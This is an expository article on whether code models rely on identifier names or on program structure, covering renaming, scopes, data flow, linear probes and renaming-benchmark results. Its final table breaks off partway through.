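# Identifier names and program structure in what code models represent

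## Identifiers, program structure and probes

Code models are language models trained largely on source code. Programmers use them to complete, summarise, search and repair programs. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, try to find out what these models represent about a program as they process it. For example, they might ask whether the numbers inside a model encode that a certain variable holds a list. Answering such questions is hard because source code carries information in two forms. One is program structure, which is whatever stays the same when someone consistently changes the names: syntax, scoping, control flow (the order in which statements run), data flow and operations. The other is identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions, classes and parameters. Most programmers choose names that tell a human reader what each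 thing is for.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes program structure and identifier names as two channels, with structure determining a program's formal behaviour and names conveying its intent. In well-written code the two agree, so a model could get a right answer about a program from either.

### One function under three sets of names

This Python function adds up a list of prices and applies a tax rate:

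```python
def total_price(prices, tax_rate):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total * (1 + tax_rate)
```

It has five identifiers, which occur ten times between them. The parameters `prices` and `tax_rate` are the inputs. The variable `total` starts at zero, the loop adds each price to it in turn, and the last line scales the sum. Here is the same function with anonymous names, neutral placeholders that carry no hint of meaning:

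```python
def func0(var0, var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var0:
        var2 += var3
    return var2 * (1 + var1)
```

And here it is with misleading names, which suggest types and a purpose that the program does not have:

```python
def find_longest_name(file_path, is_sorted):
    message = 0
    for user in file_path:
        message += user
    return message * (1 + is_sorted)
```

Given the list [10, 20, 30] and the rate 0.25, each version increases its running sum from 0 to 10, then 30, then 60, and returns 60 × 1.25 = 75.0. The third does the same arithmetic as the first, although it looks as if it searches a file for a name.

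Researchers build the renamed versions in several ways. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use placeholders like the ones above for their anonymous condition. For their misleading condition, they borrow identifiers from an unrelated piece of code, matched by kind and order of appearance. Le and colleagues assign names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that sums. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) puts a wrong type in the name, so an integer variable might have a name that suggests a string. Borrowed or invented names mostly mislead about purpose, while names containing a false type mislead about the property that a type probe is meant to recover.

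### What the three versions share

A scope is the region of a program in which a name is visible. According to the Python documentation's *4. Execution model*, a name that a function takes as a parameter or assigns in its body is normally local to that function, and each use of a name refers to the nearest enclosing scope that defines it. So `prices`, `tax_rate`, `total` and `price` exist only inside the function, while `total_price` belongs to the surrounding file. In Java, a pair of braces creates a scope. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) uses this rule to test models on snippets that declare a variable inside an `if` block and then print it after the block has ended, which is an error. A Python loop, by contrast, does not create a scope, so `price` would still hold the last price after the loop had finished.

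A syntax tree is the nested form that a parser makes out of program text. In the terms used in Python's *ast* documentation, the example is a `FunctionDef` node with its parameters and three statements beneath it: an `Assign` that sets `total` to zero, a `For` that contains one `AugAssign` (the `+=`), and a `Return`. Under the `Return` is a multiplication, with a `Name` node on its left and an addition on its right. An identifier's spelling is only a string stored in one of these nodes. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) points out that renaming a variable changes such strings at the ends of the branches but not the shape of the tree, whereas swapping two statements reorders the tree.

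A data flow graph links each use of a value to the place the value came from or was computed from. Troshin and Chirkova work with those two kinds of link, "comes from" and "computed from". For the example, the graph looks roughly like this:

| Occurrence | Link | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `prices`, line 3 | comes from | the parameter on line 1 |
| `price`, line 3 | computed from | `prices` on line 3 |
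| `price`, line 4 | comes from | `price` on line 3 |
| `total`, line 4, old value | comes from | line 2, or line 4 on the previous pass |
| `total`, line 4, new value | computed from | the old `total` and `price` |
| `total`, line 5 | comes from | line 4, or line 2 if the list is empty |
| `tax_rate`, line 5 | comes from | the parameter on line 1 |

The table also describes the other two versions if the names in it are replaced. Consistent renaming also preserves the spelling match between occurrences of the same variable, so three occurrences of `total` become three of `var2`. Anonymous names therefore remove the descriptive content of the words but keep the spelling match.

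A type is the kind of value a variable holds, such as an integer, a string or a list, and it determines which operations will work. Type annotations are optional in Python, and according to the Python documentation's *4. More Control Flow Tools* they have no effect on the rest of the function. The example has none, so a reader has to infer the types. Line 2 sets `total` to 0, which makes it a number, and the addition and multiplication are consistent with that. The structure is less definite about the type of `prices`. Line 3 requires a value that can be looped over, and line 4 requires its elements to be things that can be added to zero, but a tuple of numbers (a fixed sequence) would work as well as a list. Anyone who relied on the name `file_path` and passed in a path as a string would get a type error on the first pass through line 4.

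### When renaming preserves behaviour

Consistent renaming, or alpha-renaming, replaces a name and every reference to it without changing how the program behaves. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines a transformation as preserving behavior if, on every possible input, the old and new programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally visible effects, and either both halt or neither does. Nobody can run every input, so in practice the paper checks for identical results on a project's test suite. Renaming is simple enough to allow a stronger guarantee. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) gives a machine-checked proof for one case, with the qualification that the traces of a run contain the new names in place of the old ones. Python needs a similar qualification,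 because an uncaught error inside the second version prints a report that mentions `func0`.

The renamer must change the definition and all the references that resolve to it, and nothing else; a plain search-and-replace on `price` would also damage `prices` and `total_price`. The new name must also not already be in use. If someone renames `tax_rate` to `total`, line 2 overwrites the tax rate with zero, the last line multiplies 60 by 1 + 60, and the function returns 3,660. The data flow has changed but the syntax tree has kept its shape, so comparing tree shapes would miss the mistake. In their experiment on types, Shen and colleagues therefore check the occurrences of each binding as well as whether the code parses and compiles.

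The remaining condition is that no code outside the renamed text relies on the old name. Local variables usually meet this condition. According to the Python documentation on bytecode, compiled instructions load a local variable by its slot number but look up global variables and attributes by name. Exceptions arise when a name is also used for something besides linking a variable to its references.

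Keyword arguments are the most common problem when renaming parameters. A call such as `total_price(prices=[10, 20, 30], tax_rate=0.25)` fails once the parameters are renamed to `var0` and `var1`. Python lets programmers prevent such calls by marking parameters as positional-only, and its documentation recommends this for published interfaces so that renaming a parameter later doesn't break existing calls.

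Reflection is when code inspects or manipulates the program it belongs to, and it can turn names into data. Python's `eval` and `exec` functions, described on the documentation's *Built-in functions* page, run code held in a string. If the body of `total_price` contained `eval("total * 2")`, a tool that renamed the variable `total` but not the string would leave the function looking for a variable that no longer exists.

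Renaming an attribute or function defined outside the snippet breaks the link to its definition. If the loop ran over order items and added up `item.price`, for example, `price` would belong to a class defined elsewhere and could not safely be changed here. The same applies to a call to the built-in function `round`. In their standard setting, Shen and colleagues leave such external names unchanged. In a separate experiment, they insert a line that binds a new local name to the old object, like `var4 = round`, and use the new name from there on. This preserves the behaviour, but it adds a statement to the tree, and the original word still appears once. A snippet with anonymous names can therefore still be full of descriptive words in the methods it calls and the attributes it reads.

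### From code to hidden states

Most code models receive a program as a sequence of text, without its tree or graph. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Troshin and Chirkova give the example of `getStatus`, which splits into `get` and `Status`. The name `total_price` would probably split too, but where it splits depends on the model. Renaming an identifier can therefore change both the number of tokens in a function and their content.

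The model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions into each position, and a further computation transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. CodeLlama-7B, one of the two models that Gorgone and Carcassi study, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a function of 40 tokens yields 1,280 hidden states. The model is trained to predict missing or upcoming tokens in large amounts of code, generally without labels that give the types.

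The vector looked up at the start depends on the token, so the word `total` is represented at its position before any layer has run, but information from the rest of the program has to come through attention. Encoders such as CodeBERT draw that information from both sides of a token, while models that generate code from left to right draw it only from the text before. When a left-to-right model reaches `total` on line 2, it has not yet processed the `= 0` that makes the variable a number. A probe that gets the type right at that point must be relying on the names so far, or on what is usual at that place in a function.

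### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. To test for types, a researcher collects many programs in which each variable's type is known, either from annotations, from a type checker, or because the researcher generated the programs with chosen types. The researcher runs the model on them with its weights frozen and records the hidden state *h* at the relevant token and layer. If a name spans several tokens, Troshin and Chirkova average the tokens' vectors.

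A linear probe then computes one score for each possible type *k*:

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is a vector of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and b_k is a constant. The type with the highest score is the prediction. To train the probe, the researcher converts the scores into probabilities,

p_k = exp(score_k) / Σ_j exp(score_j),

and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p for the correct type, averaged over the training examples. Gorgone and Carcassi distinguish eight types (strings, booleans, integers, floating-point numbers, and lists of each), so a probe on CodeLlama has 8 × 4,096 weights and 8 constants, 32,776 numbers in all. That is tiny beside the model's seven billion. The smallness is deliberate, because a powerful classifier might work out the type for itself from raw ingredients in the hidden state, and its success would then reveal little about what the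 model had already computed. Troshin and Chirkova did also try a three-layer network as a probe and got similar results.

Probes are scored on examples they did not see in training. The basic measure is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, which needs a baseline for comparison. With eight equally common types, guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Gorgone and Carcassi subtract the accuracy of an identical probe trained on random labels, and the difference is known as selectivity. Troshin and Chirkova compare each probe with a simple predictor that does not use the model. Their data flow task extends the method to pairs of tokens. The probe receives the two tokens' vectors joined end to end and predicts whether the link between them is "comes from", "computed from" or absent, while the simple predictor picks the most frequent answer for that pair of tokens. Researchers usually train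 a separate probe for every layer and report the best one, so Troshin and Chirkova choose the layer on one part of the data and measure performance on the rest.

Suppose such a probe, trained on ordinary code, takes the hidden state for `total` on line 5 of the original function and correctly predicts that the variable holds a number. The model may have inferred the type from the zero on line 2 and the addition on line 4, or it may have relied on the name, since programmers seldom call a string `total`. The probe's accuracy would be the same in either case. The distinction only makes sense where the program determines the type, so Shen and colleagues, in their experiment on types, keep only variables whose type follows from the surrounding code.

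The renamed versions help distinguish the two explanations. Replacing `total` with `var2` removes the clue in the name. Replacing it with `message` makes the name suggest a string, although the program still treats the variable as a number. If a probe still predicts a number for `message`, it must be using evidence other than the name. If it switches to "string", the result is harder to interpret. Training favours whatever best separates the types in the probe's examples, so the probe may rely on names even when the hidden state also encodes the result of a proper analysis. The switch would therefore show that the probe had learned to use names, but not whether the model had worked out the correct type.

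## What names reveal about types, data flow and purpose

A name can help a model in two ways. The first is through its descriptive content, which is what the words in the name suggest about type, role or purpose. In the function that adds up prices, `total` suggests a number, and more specifically a running sum. The second is through the spelling match. The same string occurs on lines 2, 4 and 5, which suggests that all three lines refer to one variable. This clue would work just as well if the variable were named `var2` or `zebra`.

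Anonymous names remove only the descriptive content, so a model that still answers correctly with them did so without the meanings of the words, but it may have relied on repeated strings. Descriptive content helps most with types and purpose, while matching spellings helps most with data flow.

### Types from names

Much of the evidence on the descriptive content of names comes from tools that suggest type annotations for languages in which annotations are optional. Malik, Patra and Pradel (2019), in *NL2Type*, trained and tested a neural network on a corpus of 162,673 JavaScript files. The network's input is a function's name, parameter names and comments, but not its body. Its top suggestion had a precision of 84.1% (the share of its predictions that were right) and a recall of 78.9% (the share of all the types that it got right). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 81.4%.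 With only names as input, the F1 score was 70.3%. Always suggesting `string`, the most common type, would have scored 17.9%.

Some types are easier to guess than others. Functions that return a boolean, for instance, often have names beginning with `is` or `has`. The network made mistakes where a name fitted more than one type. It predicted that `Point3d.avg` returns a number, but the function averages two points and returns a point. Names and types agree often enough for a mismatch to be a useful warning. Malik and colleagues inspected 50 cases where the network's prediction differed from the programmer's annotation, and found something worth fixing in 39.

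*DLTPy* (Boone, Langerak and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to Python. Its F1 score was 82.4% for the top suggestion and 91.6% when any of the top three counted. The researchers also tested a much larger set of examples, only about a fifth of which had comments. About 70% of the examples were parameters, and for most of these the network had little information besides the parameter's name. The F1 score on this set was 71.0%, close to the names-only result for JavaScript. That score may be slightly too high, because the random split could put functions from one project, with its own naming habits, into both the training and the test data.

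Later systems added evidence from the code itself. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Code Intelligence* (2024), TypeWriter combined names and comments with the way a function uses its arguments, LambdaNet used a graph of logical constraints between types, and Typilus predicted types from a graph built by expanding the syntax tree. Names-only versions of two later systems did much worse than the JavaScript and Python tools above. *Typilus* (2020) found the exact type about 38% of the time from names alone, while the full system found it 43.5% to 56.9% of the time, depending on the kind of symbol. *PYInfer* (2021), which predicts the types of Python variables, reached about 41% from names alone and 81% with the surrounding code.

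The spread from 38% to 71% has several likely causes. The tools distinguish different sets of types, report different measures, and predict types for different things (some for function signatures, others for all variables). Removing duplicates also matters. Without the code context, most of PYInfer's examples became duplicates, because variables with similar names mostly had the same type. Removing them left a severe shortage of training data and discarded the repeated pairings of name and type that make names so informative in everyday code. The 41% therefore probably understates how much names reveal. None of these figures is a general measure of how accurately names predict types, so comparing one with the accuracy of a probe trained on other data would be a mistake.

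Accuracy also depends on how common each type is. If 85% of the variables in a dataset were strings, a tool could score 85% by always answering "string", without looking at a single name. Mutual information avoids this problem by measuring how much a clue reduces uncertainty. Suppose that a variable has one of four equally likely types. The uncertainty about the type *Y*, written H(Y), is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose also that the variable's name *N* points to the right type 85% of the time, and otherwise to each of the three wrong types equally often, 5% each. The uncertainty that remains once the name is known is

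H(Y|N) = −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits,

and the information the name carries about the type is

I(Y;N) = H(Y) − H(Y|N) ≈ 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits.

(The matching digits in 0.85 bits and 85% are a coincidence.) So a name that is right 85% of the time supplies somewhat more than half of the information needed to determine the type.

### Names from structure

The reverse task is to work out a missing name from the code around it. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested this on 175,864 obfuscated Java methods. They ran 51 recent projects through three obfuscators, tools that replace meaningful names with short, meaningless ones to make a program harder to study or copy. The total counts each obfuscator's output separately, so there are probably closer to 60,000 distinct original methods. Three language models received each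 method with a list of the class, method and field names to restore, and proposed a replacement for each. In the main series of tests, the models saw progressively more of the surrounding code, which was also obfuscated. The table gives the percentage of names they recovered exactly, averaged over methods.

| Code available to the model | Qwen | OLMo | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 5.67 | 4.63 | 9.86 |
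| Plus an outline of its class | 7.49 | 6.32 | 13.50 |
| Plus the full class | 8.35 | 6.47 | 15.77 |
| Plus the methods it calls and those that call it | 8.42 | 6.46 | 16.42 |

Fields, the variables that belong to an object or class, were the easiest to name. When given relevant code retrieved from the whole project, DeepSeek recovered 32.93% of field names exactly, compared with 13.26% of class names and 10.43% of method names. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that class names are hard because they often refer to concepts defined elsewhere in a program, whereas a method usually contains most of the logic involving a field.

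Exact recovery is a strict test. In one example, a model proposed `getResource` where the programmer had written `getURL`, and `logger` instead of `log`. Both count as failures, although neither would seriously mislead a programmer reading the code. DeepSeek's best result was 34.6% on a measure that gives credit for shared words in the right order. That is about twice its rate of exact matches, but the model still missed most of the programmers' wording.

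Besides structure, the models had some of the original words to work from, because an obfuscator cannot rename the external libraries that a program calls. The method in the example, originally `isReadable`, ends by calling the library method `canRead`, which reveals most of the answer. Text in quotation marks also survives, but it seems to have mattered less. When the researchers encrypted it in a sample of 100 methods, the scores for two of the models barely changed, while rewriting the control flow lowered them by about two to three points. DeepSeek may have had another advantage, because some of the projects could have been in its training data. The figures are therefore best read as what these models recover from structure and leftover words together.

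The 16% and the 70% or so for types come from tasks too different to show whether names reveal more about programs than programs reveal about names. A type predictor in the style of NL2Type chooses from about a thousand types, and a handful of them account for most cases. The number of possible names is practically unlimited, and `total`, `running_sum` and `amount` would all suit the same variable. Predicting names is easier with fewer choices. Troshin and Chirkova replaced every occurrence of a variable with the placeholder `var` and used probes to pick the original from the 15 most common names. The probes did better than a baseline that used only the words in the snippet. However, renaming the identifiers significantly affected the results, which suggests that the probes relied partly on neighbouring names.

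### Data flow from repeated names

For data flow, what a name means matters less than where it occurs again. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) builds a data flow graph by drawing an edge, for each assignment, from every variable on the right to the variable on the left. A model could predict many of the links in a data flow graph with the simple rule that when two occurrences have the same spelling, the later one gets its value from the earlier one.

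This rule works well on the running example. The table lists the links between different occurrences of the example's variables. Arrows point from source to destination, and the numbers are line numbers.

| Kind of link | Links | Found by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from | `prices` 1→3; `tax_rate` 1→5; `price` 3→4; `total` 2→4; `total` 2→5; `total` 4→5 | 6 of 6 |
| Computed from | `prices`→`price` on line 3; `price`→`total` on line 4 | 0 of 2 |

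The list leaves out the links from `total` on line 4 to itself, which arise because `+=` reads and writes the variable in one place. Applying the rule gives six of the remaining eight links and no false ones. The four variables occur nine times, which gives 36 possible pairs. Labelling every same-name pair "comes from" and every other pair "no link" would be right for 34 of them, or 94%. That figure is high mainly because most pairs have no link. On a test with equal numbers of "comes from", "computed from" and unlinked pairs, the same method would score about 67%, because it would miss every "computed from" pair. Both figures matter for data flow probes that use these three labels, such as those of Troshin and Chirkova and those in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024).

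Replacing the names with anonymous ones would not change either figure, because the rule depends only on which strings are equal. To find out whether a model follows values or strings, researchers need programs in which the two approaches give different answers.

One such case is a variable that gets overwritten. Suppose a function sets `x` to 0, then sets it to `b` in one branch of an `if` statement and to `a` in the other, and finally returns `x`. The returned value comes from one of the two branches, never from the initial 0. The four occurrences of `x` form six pairs, but only two of those pairs are linked by data flow. Guo and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a model might benefit from data flow as an extra input.

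Shadowing also misleads the rule. It happens when an inner scope reuses a name from an outer one:

```python
rate = 0.25

def discount(price, rate):
    return price * (1 - rate)

print(discount(80, 0.5), rate)
```

This prints 40.0 and 0.25. The `rate` inside the function is the parameter, and the `rate` in the last line is the variable from the first line. Again there are six same-name pairs and two real links. If a renaming tool gives the two variables different names, such as `var0` and `var3`, the false matches disappear. Consistent renaming must give every occurrence of one variable the same name, but it doesn't have to preserve accidental matches between different variables.

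Obfuscators often give unrelated identifiers the same name. In one example from Queyrut and colleagues, a method called `first` and a field called `index` both become `b`. Java distinguishes them by how the code uses them, but a rule based on spelling would treat them as the same identifier. Obfuscated code is therefore a different test from code with a unique placeholder for every variable, even though both lack descriptive names.

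Aliases cause the opposite problem, a real dependence between different names:

```python
basket = [10, 20]
order = basket
order.append(30)
print(sum(basket))
```

The second line gives the same list another name rather than copying it, so the third line changes what `basket` contains, and the program prints 60. The rule links `basket` in the last line to earlier occurrences of `basket` and misses the change made through `order`. A graph built only from assignments would also miss it, so a probe trained on such a graph could score perfectly without representing the alias.

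In straight-line code where every assignment gets a fresh name, the rule makes no false links but loses track of the calculation:

```python
start = 0
first = start + 10
second = first + 20
third = second + 30
result = third * 1.25
```

This produces 75.0, as the original function does. Each name has only one definition, so the rule correctly connects every use to its definition, giving four "comes from" links. The rule finds none of the four "computed from" links, one for each step from `start` to `result`. In the loop version, the repeated name `total` carried the running sum from one step to the next. Here, finding out whether `result` depends on `start` requires reading the assignments.

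### When names are redundant

Descriptive content may be informative without being necessary. Let *Y* again be the property of interest and *N* the descriptive content of the names, and let *S* be the program structure. I(Y;N) measures what the names reveal to someone who knows nothing else about the program. What they add for someone who already knows the structure is

I(Y;N|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|N,S),

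the uncertainty left by the structure minus the uncertainty left by structure and names together. Names are redundant for a property when this quantity is zero. That is bound to be so if the structure settles *Y*, since H(Y|S) is then zero and there is nothing left for the names to explain.

In the example with four types, the name alone carries 1.15 bits of information about the type, I(Y;N), but how much it adds to the structure varies. If the structure reveals nothing about the type, the name adds all 1.15 bits. If the structure narrows the type down to a known pair, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the name supplies about 0.62 of it. If the structure determines the type, the name adds nothing. A names-only predictor would do equally well in all three cases, so its performance would not distinguish them.

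The variable `total` belongs to the last case, at least when the question is whether it holds a number. The structure is less decisive about `prices`, so its name might help a little, since prices are more likely than page counts to be floating-point numbers.

Purpose is often at the other extreme. Consider a short function that calls another one:

```python
def send_reminder(customer):
    return notify(customer, 3)
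```

If `notify` is in a file that the model cannot see, and someone renames it there as well, this is what remains:

```python
def func0(var0):
    return func1(var0, 3)
```

The structure shows that the function passes its argument and the number 3 to `func1` and returns the result. It might send a third reminder, retry a payment three times or delete backups older than three days. Nothing in the visible code favours any of these, so almost all the evidence about purpose was in the names. Seeing the body of `func1` would help, which is consistent with the finding that DeepSeek recovered names better when it received more of the surrounding code.

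Without informative names, even a function's complete code may not show its purpose. The function `total_price` adds up some numbers and increases the sum by a given proportion. With different names, the same arithmetic could add a tip to a restaurant bill or a matching contribution to a set of donations. A model that describes the function as calculating tax has to get the idea of tax from a name. Using names is therefore a proper part of tasks such as summarising code, and a drop in performance after renaming does not by itself show that the model failed to analyse the program.

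Nobody can calculate I(Y;N|S) exactly for real programs, because that would require knowing everything the structure implies. Researchers can approximate it by comparing a predictor that uses structure alone with one that uses structure and names. PYInfer instead compares names alone with names plus code, which shows that the code adds a great deal, but not how well a predictor would do with the code alone.

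JSNice, an earlier tool that predicts types from the bodies of JavaScript functions, offers a closer approximation. Malik and colleagues compared it with NL2Type on the same test files, after using a program to shorten the names in JSNice's copy. Of the types that at least one tool predicted correctly, both got 64.7% right, NL2Type alone 27.8% and JSNice alone 7.5%. Names and structure thus led to the same type in about two thirds of these cases. The 27.8% is an upper estimate of what names and comments added, since a better analysis of the function bodies might have identified some of those types too.

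Static analysers have since improved. *Typify* (2026) infers Python types from the way a project uses its functions and variables, without training data or existing annotations. In an evaluation published in April, it nearly matched HiTyper, which combines static rules with neural predictions. A November paper on the same tool, also called *Typify* (2026), reports better accuracy than both traditional static analysis and deep learning, at about ten times HiTyper's speed. Part of the tool looks up similar contexts, so it could use some evidence from names. Still, its results suggest that structure determines many of the types for which earlier tools relied on learned associations. When Shen and colleagues restricted their type experiment to variables whose type the nearby code already determined, renaming changed accuracy by only −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points.

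A name is redundant if an ideal reader could infer the information it carries from the program's structure. A real model has a limited number of layers for making such inferences, so it may still rely on a redundant name because the name is easier to use than the structure.

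## How models perform when names are removed or made misleading

Researchers can directly test how much a model uses names by changing them and repeating the task. A lower score has four possible explanations. The model may have relied on the names even though the program's structure was enough to determine the answer. The names may have contained information needed for the task. The renamed code may differ so much from the training data that the model processes all of it less well. Or the familiar names may have helped the model recall a memorised program and its correct answer. To tell these apart, researchers need tests for which the explanations predict different results.

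### Four tasks with four kinds of names

Shen and colleagues compared original names with three replacements, in a framework called Face/Off. Similar names are close in meaning to the originals, anonymous names are placeholders, and misleading names come from an unrelated program. There were four tasks:

- Matching: decide whether a description fits a piece of code. The score is accuracy.
- Search: rank many pieces of code by how well they fit a description. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the right piece. It is 100 if the right piece always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.
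- Summarisation: describe a function in one sentence. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the sentence shares, in the same order, with a description written by a programmer.
- Completion: finish a function after seeing its first lines, without a description of the problem. The score is the percentage of completions that pass the tests.

The first three tasks used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code with its documentation. Completion used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and the embedding model Text-embedding-3 date from 2024. The four smaller models, which Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for the tasks, date from 2020 to 2023.

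| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
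| Summarisation | GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| | CodeBERT | 19.5 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| | CodeT5 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 20.1 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
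| | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Misleading names produced the lowest score in all 19 rows. Anonymous names usually lowered scores more than similar names did, but in completion they lowered them less, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with them than with the original names. The main results give GPT-3.5-turbo's matching accuracy with anonymous names as 67.6%, but this figure is doubtful because two further experiments in the paper give 71.5% for what looks like the same test.

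Most matching errors were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of these with the original names, 59.5% with anonymous names and 39.2% with misleading ones, and it still rejected nearly all the wrong descriptions. Llama 3 also accepted 18% of the wrong descriptions when names were misleading, compared with none when it saw the original names.

The summarisation scores are a weaker measure of how well a model has analysed a program. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of the original code, which destroys the program, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, the same as for intact code with anonymous names. Much of a summary's score can evidently come from mentioning the right topic.

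Function names mattered most for summarisation. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time. The average score was 16.8 when they replaced the function's name, 18.5 when they replaced a parameter and 19.0 when they replaced a local variable, although function names occurred least often in the code.

### Whether answers move toward the borrowed meaning

Shen and colleagues tested whether misleading names merely confuse a model or lead it to mistake the code for the program the names came from. They showed the models a piece of code with two descriptions, one of that code and one of the program that had supplied the names. Errors should favor the second program if the model relies on the names, and follow no particular pattern if it is merely confused. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

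| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

The comparison between anonymous and misleading names is the study's best evidence that models rely on names. With anonymous names, three of the four models chose about as accurately as with the original names, so the rest of the code contained enough information to choose correctly. Misleading names left that information in place, yet these models then picked the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases. Neither missing information nor a general difficulty with renamed code explains these errors. The evidence for GPT-3.5-turbo is less clear because its accuracy had already fallen 11 points with anonymous names. With misleading names, it did little better than chance.

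The other tasks showed the same tendency. Summaries of code with misleading names were most similar to the correct description, but they were more similar to the description of the program that had supplied the names than to a random description. In one completion example, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function that calculates the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. When the function had the borrowed name `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, even though the first line divided a sum by a length, which made no sense in such a function.

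Shen and colleagues warned the models that someone might have altered the names, and asked them to replace all names with placeholders before summarising the code. This narrowed the performance gap between code with original names and code with misleading names, but did not close it.

### Types that the code already determines

For their type-inference control, Shen and colleagues took 317 variables from 217 open-source Python projects and removed annotations, comments and docstrings. A model had to choose each variable's type from 15 options. The researchers then renamed only that variable, to a placeholder or to a real name associated with a conflicting type. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

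| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Anonymous | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

No score with altered names differed significantly from the score with the original names. The only statistically significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with anonymous ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the model relied on names.

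A wrong name therefore did little harm when nearby code determined the type. However, the test was easier than the other four. All the other names stayed the same, and most variables had simple types, such as numbers and strings, which the models already inferred almost perfectly. Most errors involved dictionaries, which map keys to values. The result doesn't show how these models would infer types in a program where every name was misleading.

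### Summaries and output prediction in larger models

Le and colleagues tested four larger models: GPT-4o from 2024, and DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder 480B from 2025. The code came from two benchmarks. ClassEval consists of Python classes with descriptive names, while LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest solutions, which tend to use names like `a` and `n`. The median variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench.

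For summarisation, GPT-4o graded each summary on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The table shows the scores before and after renaming.

| Code to summarise | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single method | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
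| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the code had its original names. Without them, it described line by line how the code updated a grid and never mentioned a game.

Output prediction is a stricter test of whether a model can follow a program. The model receives code and an input and must give the exact result, which the names of local variables cannot affect. Le and colleagues kept only the most complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They used four renaming schemes: placeholders, ambiguous names (made of lookalike characters), terms from an unrelated field (such as medicine), and misleading names. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over five runs.

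| Benchmark | Model | Original | Placeholder | Ambiguous | Other field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
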